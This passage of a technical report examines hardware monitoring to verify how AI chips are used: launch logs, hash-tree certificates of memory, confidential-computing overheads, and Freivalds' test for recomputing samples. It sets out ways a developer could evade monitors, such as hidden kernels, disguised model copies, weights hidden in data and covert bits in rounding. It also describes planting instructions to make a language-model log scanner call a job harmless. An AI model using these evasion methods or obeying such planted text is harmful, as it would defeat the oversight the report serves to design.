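Even a compressed log would reveal trade secrets. Anyone who finds a pattern of ten launches repeated 32 times can guess that the model has 32 layers, and the launch sizes reveal the dimensions of its matrices. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping logs at the data centre, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and exporting them only after an incident. Regulators could instead receive them after a delay, when the secrets are less valuable. In either case, the chip could regularly send the Verifier a hash of the log so that the Prover could not rewrite it later.

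### The same kernels serve training and inference

A list of kernel names or code hashes may not distinguish training from inference, because both consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Suppose *X* is the input to one layer, *W* is its weight matrix, and *Y* is its output. Inference calculates

*Y* = *XW*.

Training begins with the same calculation. It then works backwards from *G*, the gradient of the error with respect to *Y*, and performs two more multiplications:

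gradient for the input = *GW*ᵀ
gradient for the weights = *X*ᵀ*G*.

(The ᵀ swaps rows and columns.) One general-purpose matrix kernel could do all three, so a record of the code alone might show only that the GPU used that kernel many times.

The arguments in the launch commands are more informative. The third multiplication writes an array with the same shape as *W*, and a later kernel uses it to update the weights. In ordinary inference, kernels should write to the addresses that hold the weights only when the operator loads a new model. A Prover could write the updated weights somewhere else and describe that region as temporary workspace, but later launches would then have to read their weights from it. Following addresses through the log would make the deception much harder to maintain.

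Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare which operations produced each block of data, which would give the Verifier a full graph of the computation. Declaring every operation before the job starts suits a fixed sequence of inference steps, but if a model routes tokens according to their content, the developer would have to declare each operation as it happens.

Chips that only generate answers for reinforcement learning remain hard to identify because their logs also look like ordinary inference. To identify them, the Verifier would have to find out where the answers went.

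### Hiding a program from the record

A Prover could also keep most of its program out of the launch log, because a single launch can start a kernel that runs for a long time and fetches further work without another launch. SAGE's kernel similarly stays on the GPU after the initial check, receives encrypted code and commands from the enclave, and calls the code itself. If a Prover used this technique to run a forbidden training job, the log of host commands would contain one launch of an unusual kernel followed by a stream of unexplained data. The Verifier might limit how long a kernel can run, or allow only kernels it has examined.

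Approving kernels in advance works only if their code stays the same. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's GPUs have no setting that marks memory as data only, so a program can write new instructions into an ordinary buffer and then run them. WarpGuard is not designed to prevent this. A monitor under the HBM could detect writes to regions that hold code, though it would first need their locations. It might also miss a change that stays in the GPU's caches.

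Honest developers also create new code, because PyTorch and similar software can generate kernels while a job is running. The Verifier therefore cannot have a complete list of approved hashes beforehand. It could instead approve the program that generates the kernels, but it would then have to check that each new kernel came from that program.

Data can also control what unmodified code does. Suppose an approved kernel contains two branches, one for inference and one that updates weights, and a number in memory determines which one runs. The code hash is the same either way, and so is the launch command if the number's address doesn't change. To find out which branch ran, the Verifier needs the execution path, the number, or other evidence such as writes to the weights.

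Examining the code in advance also has theoretical limits. Petrie and Aarne cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what an arbitrary program will do. They are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, which mostly consist of simple operations on large arrays. A Verifier can avoid the problem by logging the operations the GPU performed, or by rejecting any code it cannot analyse.

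Sampling might be a lower-overhead alternative to a full path record. *Snap and replay* notes that some performance tools already sample the program counter, which indicates the instruction the GPU is running. A few dozen random samples would probably reveal a hidden branch that took 5% of the running time. But the accelerator die supplies these samples, so a compromised die could falsify them.

### Whether the GPU followed its instructions

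All these records assume that the GPU executes instructions as written, which a compromised die need not do.

One solution is to build a GPU whose design anyone can check. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) presents a small research GPU called Mangrove, with a computer-checked proof that its design follows its instruction set. The proof covers what the host can observe. If each kernel is correct according to the instruction set, and the host sets it up properly, the data the host downloads afterwards will also be correct. Lee demonstrated this with a 22-instruction kernel that adds two lists of numbers.

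Mangrove also keeps instructions in a separate memory that stays fixed until the program ends, so code can't change during a run. But Lee's prototype runs on a reprogrammable chip at 125 MHz, and a data-centre GPU is far more complex. The proof also covers only the design, so a Verifier would still have to establish that the factory built that design and added nothing else. On existing GPUs, the best way to check whether the chip followed its instructions is to recompute some of its results.

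### Scanning the records automatically

The launch logs of 100,000 chips would be too long for any team of inspectors to read, but software could reduce them to a short list of suspicious jobs. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to do this. A classifier could look for patterns typical of forbidden workloads, perhaps combining the log with measurements of power use and network traffic. A language model could also check the logs for more elaborate attempts at disguise. It could run inside the data centre, on the monitored chips or on separate secure hardware, to assure the developer that its secrets were not leaking.

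Both methods will make mistakes, and even a low rate of false alarms matters when forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose 100,000 jobs run in a month and ten are forbidden. A scanner that catches 90% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about ten false alarms, which inspectors could investigate individually. Nobody has yet published error rates for such a scanner tested against a Prover trying to fool it.

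Using a language model adds another risk, because the Prover writes much of the model's input. The Prover could give its functions misleading names, or include instructions in the program to classify the job as harmless. Removing names and text before the scan would help, but it would also remove some useful clues.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of compliance, and a flag alone is not enough to accuse anyone. The scanner would be most useful for deciding which jobs to examine more closely. The Verifier could ask the Prover to explain a flagged job, open the nearest memory snapshot, or recompute part of the work. It should also examine some unflagged jobs at random, since a Prover that had learned to fool the scanner would otherwise never face a closer check.

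## Certifying which data was in memory

A launch record can list the addresses that a kernel read, but it doesn't identify the data stored there. To link a job to a particular model or dataset, the Verifier needs a signed statement about that data. NVIDIA's GPUs already sign statements about their own identity and software, and a certificate for data could use much of the same design.

### What a GPU attests today

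Gu and colleagues traced the H100's attestation by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tool. It works like this:

1. The factory burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the chip's fuses.
2. When the GPU starts, it mixes this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware therefore leads to a different key.
3. A checking program collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next, from NVIDIA's root certificate down to the attestation key.
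4. The program swaps the root certificate for its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU signs its report of 64 measurements with the attestation key.
6. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

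A GPU that passes attestation is a genuine H100 running firmware that NVIDIA approved. The model's weights load afterwards, so an H100 that loads a safety-tested model and one that loads an untested model can have identical measurements.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a startup report doesn't show which data was in memory later. The Verifier still needs the report, because a running GPU hasn't necessarily passed attestation. The driver refuses work until someone sets a "ready" bit, but users can set the bit themselves, according to release notes NVIDIA (2025) published in August.

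The owner of a model can indirectly tie its weights to attested software by keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. An auditor who held the key would then know which machines could have decrypted those weights, but not what else the machines loaded.

A bigger problem is that NVIDIA designed confidential computing to protect a customer from whoever operates the machine. In one version, for AI labs with dedicated hosts, the lab's administrators and host software remain trusted. A Verifier checking that lab can't trust either. It would have to approve the software that hashes and logs the data, and make sure the lab couldn't bypass that software.

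### Confidential computing in 2026

Confidential computing is no longer limited to one GPU. Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 because their system supported no more. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed a limit of one GPU per confidential virtual machine (a TEE that holds a whole operating system) in the standard mode, but described it as temporary. Eight GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, could already share a virtual machine in a separate mode that left the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted.

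Blackwell GPUs can now do this with encrypted links. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share a virtual machine and encrypt their NVLink traffic. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum later confirmed that it worked on eight B200s (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). NVIDIA advertises protection across the whole of its newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs.

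In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200s.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
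| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance for inference. Its tests on the newer B300 found losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of users, so 98% is near the best case.

Launch commands cause much of the slowdown in inference under confidential mode. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid then captured the whole step in one CUDA graph, and the slowdown fell to 4%.

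Training loses more because its GPUs exchange much more encrypted data. A loss of 10–13% is well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept under regulation. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and assumed the system was secure. Their speed results don't show that it would withstand a hostile owner, and researchers have broken other TEEs.

Confidential mode also makes snapshots slower to export. Each GPU could exchange only about 10 GB/s with the host, because a single CPU core handled its encryption. At that speed, copying the reference accelerator's 192 GB to the host would take 19 seconds instead of 1.5. Hashing the data on the GPU or under the HBM avoids this delay for the hash, but not for the copy the Prover stores.

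### Building a certificate for data

Petrie proposes attestations of memory snapshots but doesn't specify their format. Standard cryptography would probably be enough, whether a chiplet or GPU firmware produces the attestations.

The simplest certificate would contain one hash of the entire memory. Its drawback is that the Prover would have to reveal all 192 GB to prove anything about a small part of it. A *hash tree* fixes this. The monitor divides the memory into blocks of 1 MB, which gives 192,000 blocks, and hashes each one:

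leaf = H(0, block)

It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(1, left hash, right hash)

The labels 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a block of data. The first round of pairing leaves 96,000 hashes, the second leaves 48,000, and the 18th leaves one, called the root. (If a round has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired.) The 32-byte root commits the Prover to every block and its position.

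Suppose the Verifier later asks for block 70,001. The Prover sends that block and the neighbouring hash from each of the 18 rounds, which adds 576 bytes. The Verifier hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the final result equals the root, the block is genuine. In this procedure, called *selective opening*, the Verifier reads 1 MB and the other 191,999 blocks stay with the Prover.

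Hash trees also work well for memory divided among eight stacks. Each monitor can build a tree over its own 24,000 blocks in 15 rounds, and combining the eight results takes three more. Because accelerators spread each array over all the stacks, a Verifier that wants a continuous piece of one matrix would have to open blocks from all eight.

When a block changes, the monitor has to recompute only that block's leaf and the 18 hashes above it. A monitor that tracked every write could therefore recertify the weights every minute with little computation during inference, but not during training.

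The root alone doesn't show which chip held the data, or when, so the monitor signs the root together with several other facts, each of which prevents a particular substitution.

| Signed with the root | What the Prover could do without it |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | Run a forbidden model on one chip and present a certificate from another |
| Firmware version | Use an old version of the monitor with a known flaw |
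| Address range | Certify 16 GB of approved weights and leave out the other 176 GB |
| Time | Present last month's contents as today's |
| Fresh challenge | Prepare certificates in advance with a false clock |
| Hash of the previous certificate | Remove an incriminating certificate from the middle of the series |

The *fresh challenge* is a random number from the Verifier. If it appears in a certificate, the monitor must have signed that certificate after the Verifier issued the number. The Verifier could send a new number every hour, and the monitor could include the latest one whenever it takes a snapshot. This would let the monitor choose when to take snapshots, so the Verifier wouldn't have to request each one and thereby warn the Prover.

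For example, the Verifier issues a number at 14:00, and chip 4417 takes a snapshot at 14:03. If the Verifier receives the certificate by 14:10, it was signed between 14:00 and 14:10, whatever the chip's clock showed. In a data centre without an outside connection, inspectors might have to deliver the numbers by hand, so the interval would be days or weeks and the clock would matter much more.

Including the previous certificate's hash in each new one turns the series into an *append-only log*. If the Prover alters an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Public logs of website certificates already use hash trees in a similar way. The log needs little storage. If 10,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days, they produce 1,000 certificates a day, or 300 KB at 300 bytes each.

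A chain of hashes can't show that entries are missing from the end. The Prover could discard the last five certificates and claim that the chip had been idle. If the Verifier receives every certificate promptly, it already has the missing ones. Otherwise, the chip needs to keep a count of certificates that nobody can decrease. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip store this count by burning fuses and report it with a signature and a fresh random number. O’Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could keep such records in ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply to stop attackers from causing errors by disturbing the voltage.

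### Workload certificates

A certificate for a block of data doesn't show whether the numbers are weights, training examples or temporary results. Baker and colleagues propose a broader *workload certificate*, a signed record of how a cluster produced a result. It might attest that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a text in response to a particular prompt.

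The Prover first declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and users' data. The code it loads onto the host serves as its own declaration, so the Prover doesn't declare it separately.

System software then tests the declaration. Secure boot, which allows only signed software to start, ensures that this software is present. As the job runs, the software examines the code and the data, including how the code is organised and how data moves between chips. In training, for example, the declared weights should take part in the regular exchanges in which chips combine their results, and should be the main output at the end. If another large array goes through these exchanges and the declared weights do not, something is wrong with the declaration.

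The software has to follow the data inside the cluster. Hashing only what enters as training data and what leaves as the model would be easier, but Baker and colleagues warn against this because the Prover could encode a forbidden model in a harmless-looking output file or generate training data inside the cluster.

The checks could take place in three ways. The system software could run them. The Verifier could run secret tests inside a TEE, which would return only a few bits so that the tests couldn't leak the Prover's data. Or the software could sign a log for the Verifier to examine later. The same mechanism could certify the result of a safety evaluation, which would tie the score to the weights that were evaluated.

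The Verifier also has to know that it has received every certificate. A secure count of the certificates helps, and so does adding up the computation they account for. For example, a thousand chips running for thirty days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 600,000, the Prover has to explain the other 120,000.

A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software, but the full scheme requires verifying the code and locating the models and data even when the Prover has tried to disguise them, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research challenge. Secure boot must also stay on permanently, but many chips let the owner switch it off. One suggested remedy is a counter that increases with every clock cycle the chip runs without the required firmware. Ansari judges that, across the wider field, the mechanisms treaties most need, including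 cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature.

### Exact matches and near-copies

Even a perfect certificate identifies only a string of bytes. Nobody can tell from the hash of 16 GB of weights what the model can do, who trained it, or whether the Prover had a right to use it. The certificate becomes useful when someone has examined the same bytes and recorded the same hash. An auditor could test a model or inspect a dataset once, then sign its root hash. Any number of data centres could later show that they held the approved version without another inspection. The certificate ties the audit to the exact data, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the audit.

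The match has to be exact, because changing one bit gives an unrelated hash. This works well for a list of approved data, since an honest Prover will want to keep the approved bytes intact and a dishonest one can't alter them unnoticed. But it makes a list of banned data easy to evade. Suppose the Verifier has the hashes of a forbidden model with eight billion 16-bit weights, divided into 16,000 blocks of 1 MB. The Prover can slightly change one weight in each block, or two weights in every million. The model will behave almost exactly as before, but none of its blocks will match.

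Smaller blocks hardly help, because even with 4 KB blocks the Prover has to change only about one weight in 2,000. Changing just the last bit of each of those weights would barely affect a language model's output. To find disguised copies, the Verifier needs the statistical comparisons that researchers have developed for related models, which require the weights themselves.

Legitimate changes to the data can also cause mismatches. Before training, developers convert text into tokens, shuffle it and pack it into sequences of a fixed length. If an auditor has hashed only the original files, nothing in GPU memory will match those hashes. With 8,192 tokens per sequence and four bytes per token, a sequence takes up about 33 KB, so a 1 MB block might contain thirty sequences in random order.

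The auditor could instead hash each finished sequence separately and combine the hashes in a tree. A dataset of ten trillion tokens would have about 1.2 billion sequences, and proving that one is in the tree would take only 31 hashes. The monitor could then hash the sequences at the memory locations the Prover declared and look for each hash in the tree. Alternatively, the program that prepares the data could run inside a TEE and sign a certificate linking the hash of the original files to the hash of the finished sequences. The auditor would then need to examine the program as well as the files.

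### Data that the Verifier could guess

Unlike model weights, some data in memory is predictable enough to guess from its hash. Suppose a 1 MB block contains a public document with one nine-digit identity number added. The Verifier can hash the block with each of the billion possible numbers, which takes less than three hours at 100 GB/s, and the matching hash reveals the number.

The Verifier can often avoid a search by hashing a published book or an openly available model and checking whether the result appears among the Prover's leaves. Empty blocks all have the same hash, so the number of repeated leaves shows how much memory was unused. The Verifier learns some of this even from a single opening, because the Prover has to provide the hash of the neighbouring block.

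As with any guessable commitment, the remedy is to hash a long random number, called a salt, along with each block:

leaf = H(0, salt, block)

Each block needs its own salt. If all the blocks shared one, opening any block would reveal the salt and expose the others to guessing. The monitor can generate the salts from one secret and the block's number, so the Prover has to store only that secret. To open block 70,001, the Prover reveals that block's salt without revealing the secret. Salting doesn't let the Prover substitute different data later, because finding a different block and salt with the same hash is still infeasible.

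Salting makes approved lists harder to use, because a salted leaf won't match the auditor's hash of the same data. The comparison then has to happen somewhere both sides trust, such as a TEE or a secured checking facility, which receives the data and salts and reports only whether there is a match. For a public dataset that the Prover is willing to disclose using, leaving out the salts may be simpler.

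Selective opening also lets a Verifier check data that no auditor has seen in full. Suppose a private dataset of 10 TB is divided into ten million blocks. The Prover hands over the root, and then the Verifier picks 300 blocks at random to inspect. If 1% of the blocks contain forbidden material, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 does. The Prover reveals 300 MB, or 0.003% of its data, and could insist that the inspection take place on its own premises. The Prover must hand over the root first because, if it knew the choice in advance, it could remove the forbidden material from those 300 blocks before computing the root.

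### Data that already contains the result

An approved dataset, like a decoy model, can sit in memory unused while the GPU trains on something else. Launch records provide some evidence of use because they show whether kernels read the dataset's addresses, but a kernel can read data and then discard it. Proving that a model learned from the data requires tests on the training history.

Certified data may also contain the results of computation done elsewhere. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that overwrites the model's weights with values hidden in the training data. The cluster would appear to train a new model, with every hash in the certificate correct, while actually unpacking a finished one that might have come from a forbidden run in another data centre.

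A 16 GB model hidden in a 10 TB dataset takes up only 0.16% of it. If the model fills whole blocks, an inspector who opens 300 blocks at random has a 38% chance of finding one that contains weights, and would need to open about 1,900 for a 95% chance. The inspector would also have to recognise the block as suspicious. If the Prover spreads the weights over the least significant bits of millions of photographs, each photograph still looks normal.

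Less blatant versions may be legitimate. Developers often start from an existing model or train on text that another model wrote. The certificate covers only the final run, but the earlier model may have taken far more computation to train. A rule that limits total training computation would therefore need certificates for the earlier model too, going back to random weights or to a model that the Verifier has already accepted.

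Commitments made before the run remove some of these opportunities. The Prover would give the Verifier the roots of its dataset, code and starting weights before training. It could not later replace the dataset with a cleaner one or invent a history to fit the finished model. But a Prover that already had the finished weights could hide them in the dataset before committing to it. Examining the code would help, because a program that copies values from the data into the weights looks different from one that computes gradients. The Verifier can also repeat some of the calculations to check that the committed inputs lead to the claimed outputs.

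## Rechecking a random sample of the computation

A monitor would have to be as fast as the chip to repeat everything the chip does. It can repeat a small part, and if the Prover can't predict which part, every false claim risks detection. Petrie's guarantee chiplet would check both computations and data transfers this way. In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne outline, the developer makes a specific claim about each operation, and the monitor tests some of the claims. It could work like this:

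1. The Prover declares an operation, such as multiplying the matrix at one address by the matrix at another and writing the product to a third. The declaration also gives the sizes and number formats.
2. The GPU carries out the operation.
3. If the monitor has selected this operation, it captures the inputs and the output from memory.
4. It recomputes some or all of the output and compares the results.
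5. It confirms that each input came from an earlier declared operation or from data the Prover has accounted for, such as a certified dataset.

The last step is necessary because a list of correct calculations can still describe the wrong job. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to check language model inference, notes that a Prover can commit to a consistent record from a different model. Linking each input to its source turns the list into a *compute graph*, which traces every block of data back to the starting weights and outside data. A Verifier could use the graph to add up the computation behind a model.

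### Static and dynamic declarations

The developer can declare the whole graph before the job starts or declare each operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne call these static and dynamic declarations. A static declaration lets the system examine the entire job before it runs. It suits a dense model, which performs the same multiplications whatever text it receives.

Many large models instead use a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each of 8,192 tokens to eight of them. The average expert receives 1,024 tokens, but one might receive 3,000 and another 200. The sizes of the multiplications depend on the text, so nobody can declare them in advance.

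With a dynamic declaration, the host or the GPU declares each multiplication after the router has made its choice. The monitor should check the router's calculation too, or the Prover could invent a routing to fit whatever the chip was doing.

Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic logging the most valuable target for research. They estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to develop a language for describing the operations, with a check for each one, and another four to build tools for translating kernels into that language. The list of operations should be fairly short, because accelerators mostly do a few kinds of arithmetic on large arrays.

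### Freivalds' test

The simplest way to check a matrix product is to recompute a few of its entries, chosen at random. For two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, each entry takes about 16,000 operations to compute, compared with 1.1 trillion for the whole product. If the chip did some other job and the output has nothing to do with the declared inputs, checking one entry will almost certainly reveal it. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, checking a few will probably miss the errors.

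A test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 covers every entry at once. To check that *AB* = *C*, the monitor picks a random vector *r*, often called a probe, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

The monitor calculates *Br* first, then multiplies *A* by the result, so it never multiplies two matrices. For matrices of size *n*, each of the three matrix-vector products takes about 2*n*² operations, or 6*n*² in total, while recomputing *AB* takes 2*n*³. Recomputing therefore takes *n*/3 times as many operations as the test, or about 2,700 times as many for *n* = 8,192.

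*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) gives a small example of a probe missing an error. *A* and *B* are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so *AB* is too, but the Prover claims that both rows of *C* are (0, 1). With *r* = (1, 1), both sides of the test equal (1, 1), and the false product passes. With *r* = (1, 0), the left side is (1, 0) and the right side is (0, 0), so the test fails.

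In exact arithmetic, a random probe of zeros and ones misses a false product at most half the time. If the product is false, some row of *AB* − *C* contains a nonzero number. With the other entries of *r* fixed, changing the entry that multiplies this number from 0 to 1 changes the row's result, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. With *k* independent probes, the chance of missing the error is at most 2^−*k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 probes. Drawing the entries from a larger set also lowers the chance. For arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, *Maverick* (2026) gives a bound of one divided by the number of elements.

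The monitor needs randomness to keep the savings. *Deterministic Verification* shows that the computation needed to check products of real matrices without randomness grows with the same power of *n* as the computation needed to multiply them.

The savings are smaller on real hardware. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements on an H100 with ten probes and 32-bit numbers. At *n* = 8,192, the test was 40 times faster than the multiplication, whereas the operation count would suggest about 270 times. At *n* = 1,024, it took 85% longer than the multiplication. The test does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory speed limits it. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) also warns that the test may take longer than recomputing small products, and leaves the test switched off in every configuration it evaluates.

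The test also saves no computation when the original calculation multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as when a language model generates text for one user. If the model serves 64 users at once, the test takes about 1/64 as much computation as recomputing.

Freivalds' test also reduces the data that monitoring chiplets under the HBM must exchange. Each of the eight stacks holds only part of every matrix, but each monitor can multiply its own part by the probe, and the partial results add up to the full answer. The monitors then exchange vectors of 33 KB, at four bytes per number, instead of matrices of 134 MB, which would be slow to exchange.

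The monitor also has the inputs themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor who has only a hash of secret weights can't multiply the weights by a probe. A monitor at the memory can do this multiplication without sending the weights to anyone.

### The tolerance for rounding

GPUs round their results, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when the GPU multiplied the matrices correctly. The monitor has to accept small differences, so it can miss small deliberate errors.

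Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, derived a tolerance from rounding-error theory and calibrated it on real chips. In theory, the worst-case error grows in proportion to *n*, and the typical error only about as fast as the square root of *n* log *n*. They set the tolerance at three times the largest relative difference they measured for correct products. On Blackwell workstation cards, the largest difference was about 0.02% for FP16, a 16-bit format, and 0.15% to 0.18% for BF16, a less precise 16-bit format common in training. The largest difference hardly changed between *n* = 2,048 and *n* = 16,384.

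With a tolerance of 0.06% for FP16, the test rejected a product in which the researchers had flipped a single bit. It also flagged a product that the GPU had computed with 8-bit numbers. Detecting this is useful because 8-bit arithmetic can be twice as fast, so a Prover that secretly used it could spend half the chip's time on something else.

The researchers found that, on an H200, a Prover who didn't know the probe could hide an error of up to 0.1% of the output in FP16, or 0.5% in an 8-bit format. The limit is quite sharp, since in *Kernel Contracts* the test never detected a wrong entry at half the tolerance and always detected one at 1.5 times the tolerance.

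The monitor needs a looser tolerance than a check inside the kernel would, because it can only check data that reaches the HBM. The GPU often adds up the terms of a product in 32-bit precision, then rounds the result to 16 bits before writing it to memory. *V-ABFT* (2026) estimates that a check before that rounding could use a threshold of about one part in a million. A check on the rounded output needs about one part in a thousand.

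Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) tested in *TAO* whether such small errors could change a model's output. They let an attacker adjust the result of every operation within its tolerance to try to make the language model Qwen3-8B choose a different next token. With tolerances based on differences they had measured between four types of GPU, again multiplied by three, none of the attacks worked. With worst-case theoretical limits, often 100 to 1,000 times looser, up to 12.6% of attacks succeeded. A tighter statistical version of the theory reduced this to 2.4%.

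This is a good reason to measure the tolerance rather than rely on theory alone. But Yao and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, and attacks that failed in their tests might succeed in 16-bit training, where the tolerances are much larger.

A Prover might also use the tolerance to carry hidden data. For example, a kernel could round each FP16 result to the nearest value whose last bit matches a bit of the hidden data. This roughly doubles the usual rounding error, so the results would probably still pass a tolerance of three times the usual error. At one bit per entry, each 8,192 by 8,192 product would carry 8.4 MB, which the Prover could use to move results of an undeclared job between chips.

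An exact check would remove this opening. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Hawkeye* how several NVIDIA GPUs round and add numbers inside their matrix units. The methods differ enough that one dot product of two four-number vectors came to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The A100 adds products in two stages, while the H100's generation adds 16 products and the running total in one stage and keeps an extra bit. A CPU program that copied these rules matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random products of 16 by 16 matrices and also reproduced products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

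To reproduce a result exactly, the monitor has to recompute entries directly, because Freivalds' test adds the numbers in a different order. It also needs to know the order in which the kernel combined its tiles. *Hawkeye* doesn't yet cover Blackwell, attention (the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to each other) or whole models, so monitors will need tolerances for some time.

### How many operations to check

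The earlier formula for sampled records also applies to operations if checking a false operation always reveals the error. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one false operation, the monitor must check 459 operations if 1% are false, and 4,603 if 0.1% are. Using a single probe of zeros and ones per operation could miss half the false products, which would raise the number of checks from 459 to 919. With ten probes per operation, the increase is negligible.

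Petrie and Aarne suggest a monitor fast enough to keep up with one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units, although they think a slower one might be enough. Such a monitor could fully recompute about one operation in 192. The table shows how long it would need on a chip that multiplies 284 pairs of 16,384 by 16,384 matrices per second, the rate used in the earlier estimate of log sizes.

| Share of operations that are false | Checks for a 99% chance of detection | Time on one chip |
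|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 30 seconds |
| 1% | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 52 minutes |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 8.6 hours |

A large hidden job would therefore soon be detected if it had to appear in the records as false operations, but a single false operation has a 99.5% chance of going undetected.

A monitor of this size might produce too much heat to sit in one place. If the chip draws roughly 1,000 watts, one processing unit's share is about 5 watts, which is too much for a single base die under a hot stack. Dividing the work among eight stacks would reduce this to about 0.7 watts per stack.

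Full recomputation also takes the most computation. A chip that performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second finishes an 8,192 by 8,192 product in 0.44 milliseconds. If the monitor can read 100 GB/s, the speed assumed earlier for hashing, it needs 4 milliseconds to read all three matrices for Freivalds' test, so it could test about one product in nine. Alternatively, it could recompute at least 150 random entries of every product, even if reading a matrix column also brings in unwanted data. It might be sensible to check a few entries of every product to catch outright lies, and run Freivalds' test on a random sample of products to catch subtler changes.

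The monitor should choose operations with probability proportional to the amount of arithmetic they contain. Otherwise, a Prover could hide a few enormous false operations among thousands of tiny honest ones. Suppose 1% of the operations are false but account for half of the arithmetic. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one, the monitor needs 459 checks if it chooses operations with equal probability, but only seven if it chooses them in proportion to their arithmetic.

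False alarms could become a problem at scale. Alpay and Başaran checked 139,264 products on a chip under heavy load and none exceeded the anomaly threshold, which is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about one in 46,000. If 10,000 chips each check one operation in 192 at the rate in the table, they make 1.3 billion checks a day, which could produce nearly 28,000 false alarms. Chips can also return wrong results when no one is cheating. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand did so without reporting an error.

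The monitor should save the inputs and output of every failed check so that another machine can repeat the check. A false declaration would fail wherever the job ran, but a faulty chip would probably keep failing checks after the Prover moved its job elsewhere.

The rechecking could also take place outside the monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes repeating declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and that would report only whether the results matched. This would provide much more computing power, but the trusted data centre would need the Prover's code, which might be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

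If a whole pass through a model gives the wrong result, the two sides still have to find the operation where the calculation went wrong. Yao and colleagues do this by repeatedly dividing the operations in two and comparing the results at the boundary. For four models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, this took 11 to 13 rounds, and the checking party used 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of the original pass.

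### Comparing records of data transfers

When thousands of chips exchange data, the transfers need checking as well as each chip's arithmetic. Suppose the Prover declares that chip 17 sent a 67 MB shard to chip 18. Chip 17's monitor hashes the shard as it leaves memory, and chip 18's monitor hashes what it receives. If the hashes match, the same data left one chip and reached the other. If chip 18 has no matching record, the data may have gone to a chip without a monitor. If a chip receives data that no monitored chip sent, that suggests an outside source. If the software changes the data's format on the way, the Prover has to declare that change as another operation.

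Hashing every transfer may be too slow, because NVLink carries 900 GB/s, nine times the assumed hashing speed. The monitors would then have to hash only a sample, and they would have to pick the same blocks, which they could do with a shared secret seed.

Petrie and Aarne propose a similar system for authenticating network traffic. The sender attaches a tag to every block, but the tag is real only for blocks that the seed selects. The receiver checks a random sample of the real tags, so that an attacker can't use its checks to learn which changes would go undetected. If one tag in ten is real and the receiver checks one in five of those, it checks 2% of the traffic. An attacker who alters 228 blocks then has a 99% chance of being caught. The cryptographic hardware should run all the time, because its activity might otherwise reveal which tags were real. The system could also check the most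 important blocks, such as the declarations, every time.

Some networks change the data on purpose. During training, chips add their gradients together, and certain network switches can do the addition as the data passes through, so the sum that arrives doesn't match what any single chip sent. Petrie and Aarne would give those switches monitors as well. A random probe might also work, because addition is linear, which is the property Freivalds' test relies on. Each monitor would multiply its chip's gradients by the same secret list of random numbers and add up the results. The senders' totals should add up to the total for the combined gradients, within the rounding tolerance, so each monitor would have to share only one number.

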